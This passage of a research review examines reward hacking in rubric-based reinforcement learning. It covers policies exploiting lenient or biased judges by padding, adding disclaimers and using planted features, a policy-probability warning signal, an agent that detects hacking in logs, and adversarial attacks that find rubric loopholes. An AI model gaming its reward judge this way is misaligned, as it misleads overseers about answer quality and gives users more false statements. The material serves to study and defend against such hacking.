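The four runs contained 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds. The examples here illustrate these kinds using the headache prompt.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion passes for the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires blurred vision and swelling, but the answer mentions only blurred vision |
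| Something implied passes as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires an explanation of how ibuprofen harms the fetus, but the answer only says to avoid it in pregnancy |
| A related point passes for the required one | 29.4% | The criterion requires same-day care, but the answer suggests raising the headache at the next appointment |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect fundamental limits of checking answers against rubrics rather than blind spots of one model. That may be right, but they told GPT-5.4 that the judge had been fooled and asked it why, so it would have given a reason even where the panel was mistaken.

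Flaws in the rubric also partly cause the first kind of error. The judge's instructions say to fail a criterion if any part of it is missing, but the generator shouldn't have combined the parts into one criterion.

Yang and colleagues found the same divergence with newer policies trained on RubricHub. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade its answers to questions from other sources. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. After science training, the score Sonnet gave on a set of research questions fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then every science answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

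A judge that was merely stricter would give lower scores throughout, but its scores wouldn't fall while the other judge's rose. Sonnet's errors could still have changed as the answers did. However, the decline in science is large and also appeared in policies with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini credited 41.5% of the criteria that Sonnet rejected and rejected 2.5% of those Sonnet credited. Before training, in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with the panel, its medical errors were much more even, at 10.3% and 6.8%. The policies, questions and reference judges differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but training should have this effect because it makes answers that get undeserved credit more likely and answers that are wrongly refused credit less likely. Judge errors that look random on a fixed set of answers can therefore become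 a consistent bias in the policy's favour.

### A warning signal in the policy's own probabilities

Running three large models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

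$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer written with access to the rubric $C$, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because an answer written to fit a rubric is more probable when the policy is also given that rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers from the prompt alone.

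The gap stopped closing partway through training in both weak-judge runs but kept closing to the end in both strong-judge runs. In all four, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The policy can provide this signal because it is much better at following a rubric it can see than at learning one through rewards. In the weak-judge medical run, the original model earned a panel reward of 0.75 when it could see the rubric, while the trained policy never exceeded 0.38 without it.

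The gap measures progress towards meeting the rubric's criteria, so it can reveal errors by the judge but not errors in the rubric. It looked best in the two runs with strong judges, where most of the remaining problems seem to have come from the rubrics.

### When the judge follows the rubric

To look for rubric error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the original model on 500 prompts. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

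| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained policy's answers were more complete but worse on everything else. They were also nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters instead of 2,100.

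However, the instructions for the panel without rubrics favored shorter answers. They list conciseness and relevance as separate qualities, and under them a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of errors rather than the share of claims that are wrong. One or two minor errors earn a 5, and three or four errors earn a 3. An answer with three times as many claims would therefore tend to score lower even if its claims were just as reliable.

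Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 prompts through training and found that answers meeting more of the rubric's demands for content made more claims, both right and wrong, but the share of wrong claims was no higher. A patient would still read more false statements. How much worse the longer answers are overall depends on how the reader weighs those errors against the extra correct information, and no human experts compared the two sets of answers.

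Overall quality, as judged by GPT-5.4 without rubrics, declined in all four runs. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the decline from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

On HealthBench, the policy from the strong-judge medical run scored about 10 points higher than the original model under the physicians' rubrics, but the panel without rubrics rated it slightly lower overall (4.41 against 4.64) and lower on factual correctness (4.36 against 4.78). This makes reported gains on the benchmark harder to interpret. Li and colleagues saw accuracy, completeness and communication scores rise together, and took this as a sign that their policy wasn't over-optimizing one quality. Those three scores also come from rubrics, so they could miss extra errors that no criterion mentions.

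### Criteria for presence and for absence

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics favour long answers because most criteria reward including something. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 RubricHub rubrics. Criteria that reward including something made up 90.2% of the weight, and those that require the absence of errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. The largest group, with 49.4%, requires a specific statement. In HealthBench, which has explicit penalties, the split is 76.1% to 22.5%.

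In the strong-judge medical run, the weighted share of presence criteria that the panel considered met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing what could be wrong with it. A generator can turn each point in a reference answer to the headache question into a criterion, but the reference answer gives little indication of the mistakes a policy might make, such as giving the wrong week of pregnancy, inventing a maximum dose or calling blurred vision normal. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which proposes heavier weights for absence criteria, makes the same point in its grading instructions. *CARE* (2026) likewise distinguishes criteria with loopholes from rubrics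 that fail to cover a new kind of bad answer.

A general criterion such as "contains no false medical statements" covers every factual mistake, but it doesn't supply the facts needed to judge the answer, and a yes/no verdict can penalize only the first mistake. Suppose this criterion is worth 5 points, and each extra claim has a 20% chance of meeting another 5-point criterion and a 10% chance of being false. On average, the first extra claim gains 1 point and loses half a point. Once one false statement has failed the criterion, further false statements lose no more points.

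The imbalance in RubricHub is also partly deliberate. When Li and colleagues added penalty criteria, the trained policy scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 when trained without them. They attribute the drop to the judge, gpt-oss-120b, grading negative criteria poorly, and they left penalties out. Their test may understate the value of penalties, because HealthBench gives most of its weight to criteria that reward the presence of content.

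Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between this imbalance and the decline in quality correlational. Within a prompt, answers that met more presence criteria were longer (correlation 0.53), while meeting absence criteria had no relation to length. But presence scores and length both rose during training, so something else about training could have caused both. Training the same policy on rebalanced rubrics would test whether the imbalance causes the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

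### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which judge errors a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding an error themselves. They treat a judge's score as a sum:

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Hacking occurs when $B$ rises on average and $r_{\text{true}}$ doesn't. Wang and colleagues can't observe either directly, so they use a rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B as the "clean" measure of quality. The same model checks each answer for one chosen feature, and the training reward is the clean score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present.

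The four planted biases favoured particular words, a warm tone with blessing phrases, self-praise, and a fixed format. Training Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with explicit constraints, led to reward hacking in six of the eight runs. The policy never learned to exploit the warm tone on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced them there.

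They defined hacking as starting once the gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature had both passed a threshold. The last column gives the trained policy's score on IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others.

| Training set and bias | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
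| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. All six hacked policies scored lower than the model trained without the bias, and four scored lower than the original model before training.

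The odds ratio helps to explain when hacking started. It compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. On each training set, hacking started later in runs with a lower ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy picks up a feature early if it tends to appear in good answers, because training then rewards the feature along with the good answers. With three runs per training set, this order would occur by chance one time in 36, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested.

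After that, hacks seemed to spread faster when the policy could perform them more easily. The fixed format spread slowly, and Qwen3-4B could produce it on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

### Detecting the hacks from training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and then narrows down when the change began.

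It detected hacking in all six runs. The best version's estimate of when hacking began was off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the VerInstruct format run, where hacking emerged gradually. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, also detected all six, but its average error was larger, at 33 to 70 steps depending on the underlying model. A simpler monitor that examined 16 checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six runs, and giving it the rewards didn't help.

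These results may not carry over to ordinary training. All six test runs contained hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features also leave obvious traces, such as frequent use of the word "empower" or a closing "feel free to ask". The most common kind of error in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, such as naming one warning symptom when the criterion requires two, leaves no such trace.

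### Natural and planted hacks compared

Mahmoud and colleagues studied errors that real judges made on rubrics that developers actually use, but they had to infer those errors from a panel that also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence about cause because they knew exactly which bias they had added and could compare the result with training without it. However, their clean judge is also a language model. Two authors checked it on answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

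In both studies, the training reward kept rising after an independent measure had levelled off or begun to fall, and benchmark scores suffered. A policy can therefore exploit judge errors while its training reward rises. Both studies also found real improvement before or during the hacking, so a policy that scores higher than it did at the start of training may still be worse than an earlier checkpoint.

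*RubricArmor* (2026) cites Mahmoud and colleagues for policies that satisfy the letter of a rubric, and Wang and colleagues for policies that exploit a judge's hidden biases. Wang and colleagues' design can reveal only the second problem, because it treats a careful reading of the rubric as true quality and so can't detect errors in the rubric itself. By that standard, Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge medical run would look like a success, because its judge mostly agreed with the panel about which criteria the answers met and the rubrics barely penalized the extra false statements.

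## When one model writes the rubric, answers and grades

A policy can exploit a judge even when separate models write the rubrics, answer the prompts and grade the answers. In some training systems, one model does two of these jobs or most of all three. This is cheaper, and it lets the rubrics change as the policy improves. However, a gap in the model's knowledge can then affect both the answer and the test of that answer, and the gap won't show in the score. Policies have improved in published experiments of this kind, mostly with help from outside the loop. When researchers removed some of that help, the rubrics got worse in one study and the policy's gains became narrower in another.

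### What each overlap can hide

| Jobs one model does | Error that can go unnoticed | Headache example |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the rubric and answers | An omission | The model doesn't connect the headache with pre-eclampsia, so neither the answer nor the rubric mentions warning symptoms |
| Answers and grades | A misreading of a sound criterion | It recommends Disprin, thinking that this is paracetamol, and passes itself for avoiding aspirin |
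| Writes the rubric and grades | A criterion with a false standard behind it | It requires "the correct week for stopping ibuprofen" and has the wrong week in mind |
| All three | Any of these | It believes that ibuprofen is safe until week 34, recommends it, requires the recommendation and gives full marks |

Siro and colleagues found that models apply their own rubrics most consistently, but the table shows why this consistency is weak evidence of quality. In RubricBench, judges did far worse with rubrics they wrote themselves than with human-written ones.

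Using separate models makes some of these errors visible. Suppose a policy omits an important warning on 20 of 100 prompts because it lacks information about the danger. If a different model writes the rubrics and also lacks such information for a fifth of prompts, but independently of the policy, it would still write the missing criterion for about 16 of those 20 prompts. If the policy writes its own rubrics, it will write the criterion for none of them. A rubric generator with training data similar to the policy's would fall somewhere in between.

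### Writing an easy test

The simplest failure occurs when a policy earns reward for meeting criteria it has just written. In GRPO, a lenient rubric has little effect when it applies to the whole group, but it matters when each answer comes with its own rubric.

Suppose the policy makes two attempts at the headache question. In the first, it writes two criteria, "answers the question about ibuprofen" and "uses clear language", and meets both, for a score of 1.00. In the second, it writes five equally weighted criteria, including one on same-day care for blurred vision, and meets four, for a score of 0.80. The first attempt receives a credit of +1 and the second −1. Training therefore favours the easy rubric and an answer that may not mention blurred vision.

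*Think-with-Rubrics* has this incentive and a guard against it. The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, writes a rubric and then an answer, and its reward has three parts:

$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{gold}}+0.5\,R_{\text{self}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

A separately trained judge scores each answer on two rubrics. $R_{\text{gold}}$ is the score on a rubric supplied for the prompt, and $R_{\text{self}}$ is the score on the policy's own rubric. The supplied rubrics are labelled "golden", but they come from the OpenRubrics dataset, so they are also largely machine-written. The format term is a safeguard that, if the output has the right structure, equals 1 for a rubric with ten criteria and falls steadily to 0 at five or fifteen.

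Cutting a rubric from ten criteria to six lowers the reward by 0.16, so the policy gains only if the score on its own rubric rises by more than 0.32. But this safeguard only counts criteria, so ten trivial ones satisfy it completely. When the researchers removed the count from the reward, the average rubric on EvalAgent, a set of open-ended tasks, shrank from 8.3 criteria to 4.5, and the share of expert criteria that the answers met fell from 50.1% to 45.6%. Scores on two tests of explicit instructions hardly changed. The shorter rubrics tended to merge several requirements into one criterion, which also gives a judge more chances to pass an answer that meets only part of a criterion. The supplied rubrics still contributed to the reward in this test, so it doesn't show what happens when both they and the count are removed.

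### Better answers from worse rubrics

To test whether the policy's rubrics improved, the researchers had an ordinary Qwen3-8B model use them to choose the best answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table compares the results with the policy's own performance.

| Training | Instruction following, three-test average | EvalAgent | Judging accuracy with the policy's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
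| Warm-up only | 53.2 | – | 71.7 |
| Reward from supplied rubrics | 56.8 | 47.8 | 74.6 |
| Reward from its own rubrics | 57.2 | 43.0 | 68.1 |
| Both | 57.9 | 50.1 | 73.6 |

When only its own rubrics counted toward the reward, the policy followed instructions better than before, but its rubrics became worse guides for another model. *Think-with-Rubrics* describes these rubrics as control cues for the policy's own writing. On that reading, a rubric works as a plan and can be useful without being a good test. The supplied rubrics improved the policy's rubrics even though the reward never compared the two directly.

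The paper says self-written rubrics help because they make rubric and answer more consistent. After warm-up, answers scored about 60% on the policy's own criteria, averaged over two benchmarks. Training the policy on its own rubrics raised this to 72%, but so did training it on the supplied rubrics alone. Consistency therefore doesn't explain what the self-reward adds. The three kinds of reward also differ little on instruction following, and the study has no repeated runs to show how much those differences vary by chance.

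Even the version that scores only the policy's own rubrics relies on outside input. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 5,000 warm-up examples, the judge learned from verdicts filtered by preference labels, and the target of ten criteria came from OpenRubrics.

### Learning from earlier answers

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, removed more of the outside information. One Qwen3-8B model both answers prompts and writes rubrics, with a different instruction for each job. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, is the judge and never changes. Training alternates between 50 steps of answering and 50 steps of rubric writing. During the latter, the reward for a rubric $r$ on prompt $q$ is

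$$R(r)=0.7\,\left[J(q,r,a^{+})-J(q,r,a^{-})\right]+0.3\,F(r)$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format. The answer $a^{+}$ comes from the current policy, and $a^{-}$ comes from the same policy 20 to 100 steps earlier. The model learns to write rubrics that score its newer answers above its older ones, without anyone having to label which answer is better.

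This works only if newer answers are better. Suppose the older answer to the headache question mentions blurred vision but not harm to the fetus, and the newer one does the reverse. A criterion on fetal harm then increases the generator's reward, and a criterion on blurred vision reduces it. The generator learns to write criteria that favour whatever has changed, and the next round of policy training pushes the policy further in that direction. If the policy has started to pad its answers, the rubrics can come to reward padding.

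Rewarding a rubric generator for distinguishing between responses may also lead it to add unnecessary requirements. *C2* (2026) trains a generator this way and reports a blind check of 80 rubrics from before training and 80 from after. The number that went beyond the prompt rose from 10 (12.5%) to 15 (18.8%), a difference that chance could explain.

EvoLM's rubrics became more specific during training. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained generator puts 80% of the weight on giving the answer 144. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria that state an expected value rose from 7% to 19%. Li and colleagues point out that even a small judge can check for a stated number. The generator's instructions ask for criteria of this kind and suggest a weight of 0.8, so the strategy didn't come from training alone.

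The 144 came from the model's own solution, not from an answer key. If the model had calculated 140, correct answers would have lost most of their marks. Training on these grades reinforces the model's usual answer, which can help if that answer is right and the model only sometimes slips, but reinforces the mistake if the usual answer is wrong.

### How much EvoLM improves the policy

The EvoLM policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics with the same judge. About 2.3 of those 2.6 points come from the coding test HumanEval+, where EvoLM scored 86.2% and the other policy scored 58.7%. Another policy trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics, with a different way of scoring answers, reached 77.4% on that test. On AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to open-ended work, EvoLM scored 42.2%, below the policies trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1 (45.5%)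 and from the untrained Qwen3-8B (45.9%).

Two variations make it hard to credit the policy's average score to better rubrics. In one, Li and colleagues used a judge with 0.6 billion parameters. With the generator's rubrics, it chose the best answer on RewardBench 2 22% of the time, about as often as guessing would, since most questions offer four answers. The policy still averaged 67.9%. In the other, they left out the reward for format and used a simpler reward for ranking. Only 23% of the rubrics had the required format by the end, but the policy averaged 69.5%. If the average is about the same with nearly useless judging and with mostly malformed rubrics, it is a poor measure of rubric quality.

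There is better evidence that the rubrics themselves improved. With the original Qwen3-8B as judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 39.7% using the untrained generator's rubrics to 62.4% using the trained generator's. The change was small for judges from other model families. Accuracy rose from 40.5% to 43.9% for OLMo-3-7B and fell slightly for Mistral-7B. The trained generator may have partly learned what Qwen models respond to.

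Li and colleagues also compared the rubrics with physicians' rubrics on pairs of HealthBench answers. With the small judge, EvoLM's rubrics agreed with the physicians' order 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics and 53.0% for the untrained model's. Guessing would give 50%, so a policy trained on EvoLM's rubrics would still often get the wrong signal about medical answers.

Using separate models to write the answers and the rubrics raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 46.0% to 48.4%, but the policy's average stayed at 69.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared model may write criteria that its own answers already meet. The full method made little difference for OLMo-3-7B, whose policy averaged 64.0% with it and 63.9% with rubrics from the model's untrained version.

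### Training the rubric and the policy against each other

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates the policy and the rubric generator at every training step. Both start from the same model, with a separate set of small add-on weights for each role. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and the generator writes several rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 grades every answer on every rubric. The policy's reward is its average score across the rubrics, which reduces the effect of any one badly written rubric.

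The generator's reward has four equal parts:

- how widely the rubric spreads the answers' scores
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how closely it resembles the physicians' rubric for the same HealthBench prompt
- how much the answers improve on the physicians' rubric when the policy revises them using the generated one

The generator is rewarded for spreading out the policy's scores, not for lowering them, although Ding and colleagues call the process adversarial. A rubric that scores three answers 1.0, 0.5 and 0 produces the same spread as one that scores them 0, 0.5 and 1.0, so the spread doesn't show whether a rubric ranks the answers correctly. Only the two parts of the generator's reward that use the physicians' rubrics favour the correct order.

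In a version without the physicians' rubrics, the generator earns a reward if revised answers score higher on the rubric it wrote. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. RaR-Medicine uses machine-written medical rubrics, MT-Bench scores general conversation from 1 to 10, and FollowBench tests how well models follow instructions with several constraints.

| | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
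|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| After warm-up | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.5 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the policy kept about four-fifths of its gain on HealthBench but scored below the untrained model on the other three tests. Ding and colleagues present this version as evidence that the interaction between answering and evaluating is a rich enough signal by itself. The HealthBench result supports this only for the kind of prompt used in training.

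The policy trained on fixed physicians' rubrics had similar losses elsewhere, so these losses aren't peculiar to self-written rubrics. On RaR-Medicine and FollowBench, most of the decline happened during the warm-up, when the model imitated answers from DeepSeek-R1. The physicians' rubrics therefore seem to have helped the full method recover from the warm-up, as well as keep the generator from drifting. Each experiment ran only once, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing.

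The rubric generators themselves improved little with training and stayed close to chance on RubricBench. Rubrics from the untrained 4B model led to the preferred answer 48.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% after training with the physicians' rubrics and 51.0% after training without them.

### Grading its own answers

A policy can also grade its own answers against a rubric supplied by someone else. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B this way on 4,000 HealthBench conversations with physicians' rubrics. They tested it on the 1,000 hardest conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The score rose from 0.147 before training to 0.446 when a fixed copy of the original model graded answers during training, and to 0.486 and 0.500 in two runs where the current policy graded them.

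GPT-4.1 gave the final scores, so lenient self-grading alone does not explain these gains. Qwen3-32B did grade itself leniently, giving the answers it wrote before training an average of 0.288, nearly twice GPT-4.1's 0.147, but uniform leniency does no harm in GRPO. The policy's agreement with physicians' verdicts also held up during training. However, its answers grew longer and less clear, and physicians had written all the criteria. When Ye and colleagues used synthetic training data instead, the policy still improved but did worse than with the expert data.

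In the research-plan study by Goel and colleagues, the judge was a frozen copy of the policy, and its scores rose throughout training. Scores from an outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rose with them at first but began to diverge after about 120 steps, as the plans gained superfluous detail. The team used the checkpoint from step 100, so the outside judge's scores helped determine which policy produced the plans that experts preferred. The frozen copy's scores alone would have given a developer no reason to stop at that step.

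The rubrics, drawn from published papers, also contributed to the improvement. In a smaller experiment, Claude judged that a 4-billion-parameter policy met 12.0% of criteria before training and 29.7% after training with a larger Qwen judge. Training with general guidelines but no rubrics for the individual goals raised the score to only 20.9%, about half the gain.

Developers also use self-grading to train large commercial models, including DeepSeek-V4. Kimi, the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a system in which its K2 model acts as its own critic, giving rubric-based feedback on tasks without checkable answers. According to Nain's *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, the critic first learned from preference data. It then ranks answers in pairs against several sets of rubrics, including some that people annotated, and training on tasks with checkable answers keeps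 refining it. This training corrects the critic without relying on its own judgments, but it helps with open-ended work only if skill at judging mathematics or code carries over to judging prose.

### Keeping pace and checking

One argument for closed loops is that fixed rubrics become less useful as more answers meet all their criteria. The experiments modestly support this. EvoLM averaged 69.3% when rubrics and policy developed together, and 68.0% or 68.3% when the rubric generator finished training first. In EvoRubrics, freezing the generator also produced a weaker policy. However, the one-point difference between EvoLM runs is weak evidence, because changes to settings moved the average by as much as three points.

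A generator that keeps pace with the policy by learning to separate its current answers also has a reason to drop a criterion that all of them fail, even if it is the most important one. Suppose a rubric's positive weights add up to 2.0, and the generator adds a criterion on blurred vision with weight 1.0. If no current answer mentions blurred vision, each answer earns the same points as before, but its total is divided by 3.0 instead of 2.0. The spread of the scores shrinks by a third, and so does the part of the generator's reward in EvoRubrics that depends on that spread.

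The other argument is that checking is easier than answering. Goel and colleagues rely on it, convincingly in their case, because the judge sees a rubric based on a paper that the policy never sees. Likewise, a judge given a physician's criterion about blurred vision only has to look for the symptom in the answer. But if the model must write that criterion from the prompt alone, it needs the same knowledge it would need to mention blurred vision in its own answer.

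A model may still be capable of better answers than it usually gives. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, models that had only gone through the warm-up averaged 51.2 when they answered directly, 52.0 when they reasoned freely first and 53.2 when they wrote a rubric first. Writing a rubric may bring up points that the model would otherwise leave out, and training can make this routine. Goel and colleagues similarly suggest that their training mainly draws out abilities the model already has.

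This doesn't help with facts that the model lacks or has wrong, and agreement between its rubric, answer and grade doesn't show which facts those are. Ding and colleagues warn that training both roles from one model may amplify shared biases. Before training, a developer could roughly gauge the risk by asking the model many times to list what a good answer to the headache question should cover, then having an obstetrician read the lists. If some of them include pre-eclampsia, the loop can select that criterion, provided that its reward doesn't discard it. If none do, the criterion will have to come from outside the model.

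## Which repairs have been tested

Researchers have tried to repair rubric rewards by rewriting criteria, selecting among them, combining verdicts differently, varying the rubric during training and helping the judge. Several of these repairs produced better policies than ordinary rubric rewards did. The two tested over long training runs slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it.

### Attacking the rubric first

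Over thousands of attempts, a policy stumbles on the gaps in its rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for those gaps before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, begins with a rubric that a model writes from the prompt alone, then repeats five steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
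2. The judge grades the answer, and the attack goes ahead only if it earns full marks.
3. A second model, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The judge confirms that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer model checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. For the headache rubric, an attacker could give all the right drug advice and then tell the patient to sleep off any blurred vision. That answer would earn full marks, and the repair would add a criterion on warning symptoms if the second model detected the danger. In the main tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled every role except the judge's. Gaps in that model's knowledge can therefore still leave flaws in the rubric undetected,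 although dangerous advice may be easier to spot in a finished answer than to foresee when writing a rubric.

Across nine sets of paired answers, accuracy at picking the better answer was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the original rubrics and 74.0% with the best other method. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench, so added length doesn't explain the gain.

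The choice of rubric generator could matter more than the repair. On JudgeBench, RubricArmor raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%, but GLM-5.1's rubrics scored 85.4% without repair and 86.3% with it. JudgeBench questions have objectively correct answers, which a strong generator can write into the rubric. On Chat-Hard, a set of subtle instruction-following comparisons, GLM-5.1's rubrics scored 72.6% without repair and 5.4 points higher with it.

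Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies on rubrics for about 2,000 real user questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 then graded the policies on the hardest HealthBench conversations, using physicians' rubrics. Qwen3-4B scored 35.3 before training, 36.0 after training on unrepaired rubrics and 37.9 after training on repaired ones. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5-7B were 28.9, 29.6 and 32.2. This is a fair test of the rubrics because training did not use the physicians' criteria, but the two judges are closely related models and may favor similar responses.

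These runs were also short, at fewer than 50 updates (three passes through 2,000 questions, 128 at a time). In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, quality rose for at least 200 steps before it fell. Steps differ in size between studies, but RubricArmor's runs probably ended too early to show whether repaired rubrics resist exploitation.

### Trying criteria out on sample answers

A criterion can read well and still fail to separate good answers from bad ones. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks both properties. Its method splits broad qualities into a tree of narrower ones. At each split, a model first rejects criteria that are unclear, irrelevant or redundant. Two judges then apply the remaining criteria to six sample answers, two each from a strong, a medium and a weak model. The method favors criteria whose scores vary between answers but not between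 judges.

Criteria have to be checked for meaning before they are selected by how they score sample answers. In a preliminary test on 750 pairs from RubricBench, selecting criteria only by how they scored sample answers produced the widest spread of scores, but 18% of the selected revisions were invalid for the task. Checking meaning first removed the invalid revisions. Accuracy still rose only from 48.1% with ordinary criteria to 49.9% with both checks, about the same as guessing.

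The selection formula may be partly responsible. It rewards variation between the six answers regardless of whether the strong model's answers score higher than the weak model's. A criterion that consistently favours the worse answers therefore scores as well as one that favours the better answers.

The full method did better, with the highest accuracy on five of six other sets of paired answers, but some of its leads were small. On JudgeBench it reached 64.3%, compared with 63.1% for the same judge without a rubric. Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 38.9 after training on the method's rubrics and stayed at 38.1 after training on ordinary machine-written ones. The judge in both training and testing was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that made many mistakes even on Pan and colleagues' easier verdicts, so the 0.8-point gain is weak evidence that the answers improved.

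### Difficulty and discrimination

Test designers have a more formal way to describe how a question behaves. Item response theory estimates the chance that a test-taker passes a question from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question. Applied to rubrics, the answers are the test-takers and the criteria are the questions. The two-parameter version is

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

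Here $\theta$ is the quality of the answer. The difficulty $b$ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination $a$ is how steeply that chance rises with quality around that point.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to five criteria for judging search results. The last two columns apply its estimates to two imaginary documents, one with a quality of 0 and a better one with a quality of 2.

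| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance at quality 0 | Chance at quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the right topic | −2.57 | 1.17 | 95% | 100% |
| Contains useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 89% | 99% |
| Discusses the specific thing asked about | −0.25 | 0.94 | 56% | 89% |
| Answers the question directly | 0.71 | 1.16 | 31% | 82% |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 6% | 19% |

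The topic criterion hardly helps to tell these two documents apart, because both nearly always pass it. The direct-answer criterion is much more useful, although its discrimination is almost the same. Testers measure this usefulness as information, $a^2P(1-P)$, where $a$ is the discrimination and $P$ is the chance of passing. For a given discrimination, information is greatest when the chance of passing is one half. At a quality of 0, the direct-answer criterion provides 0.29 units of information and the topic criterion provides 0.06.

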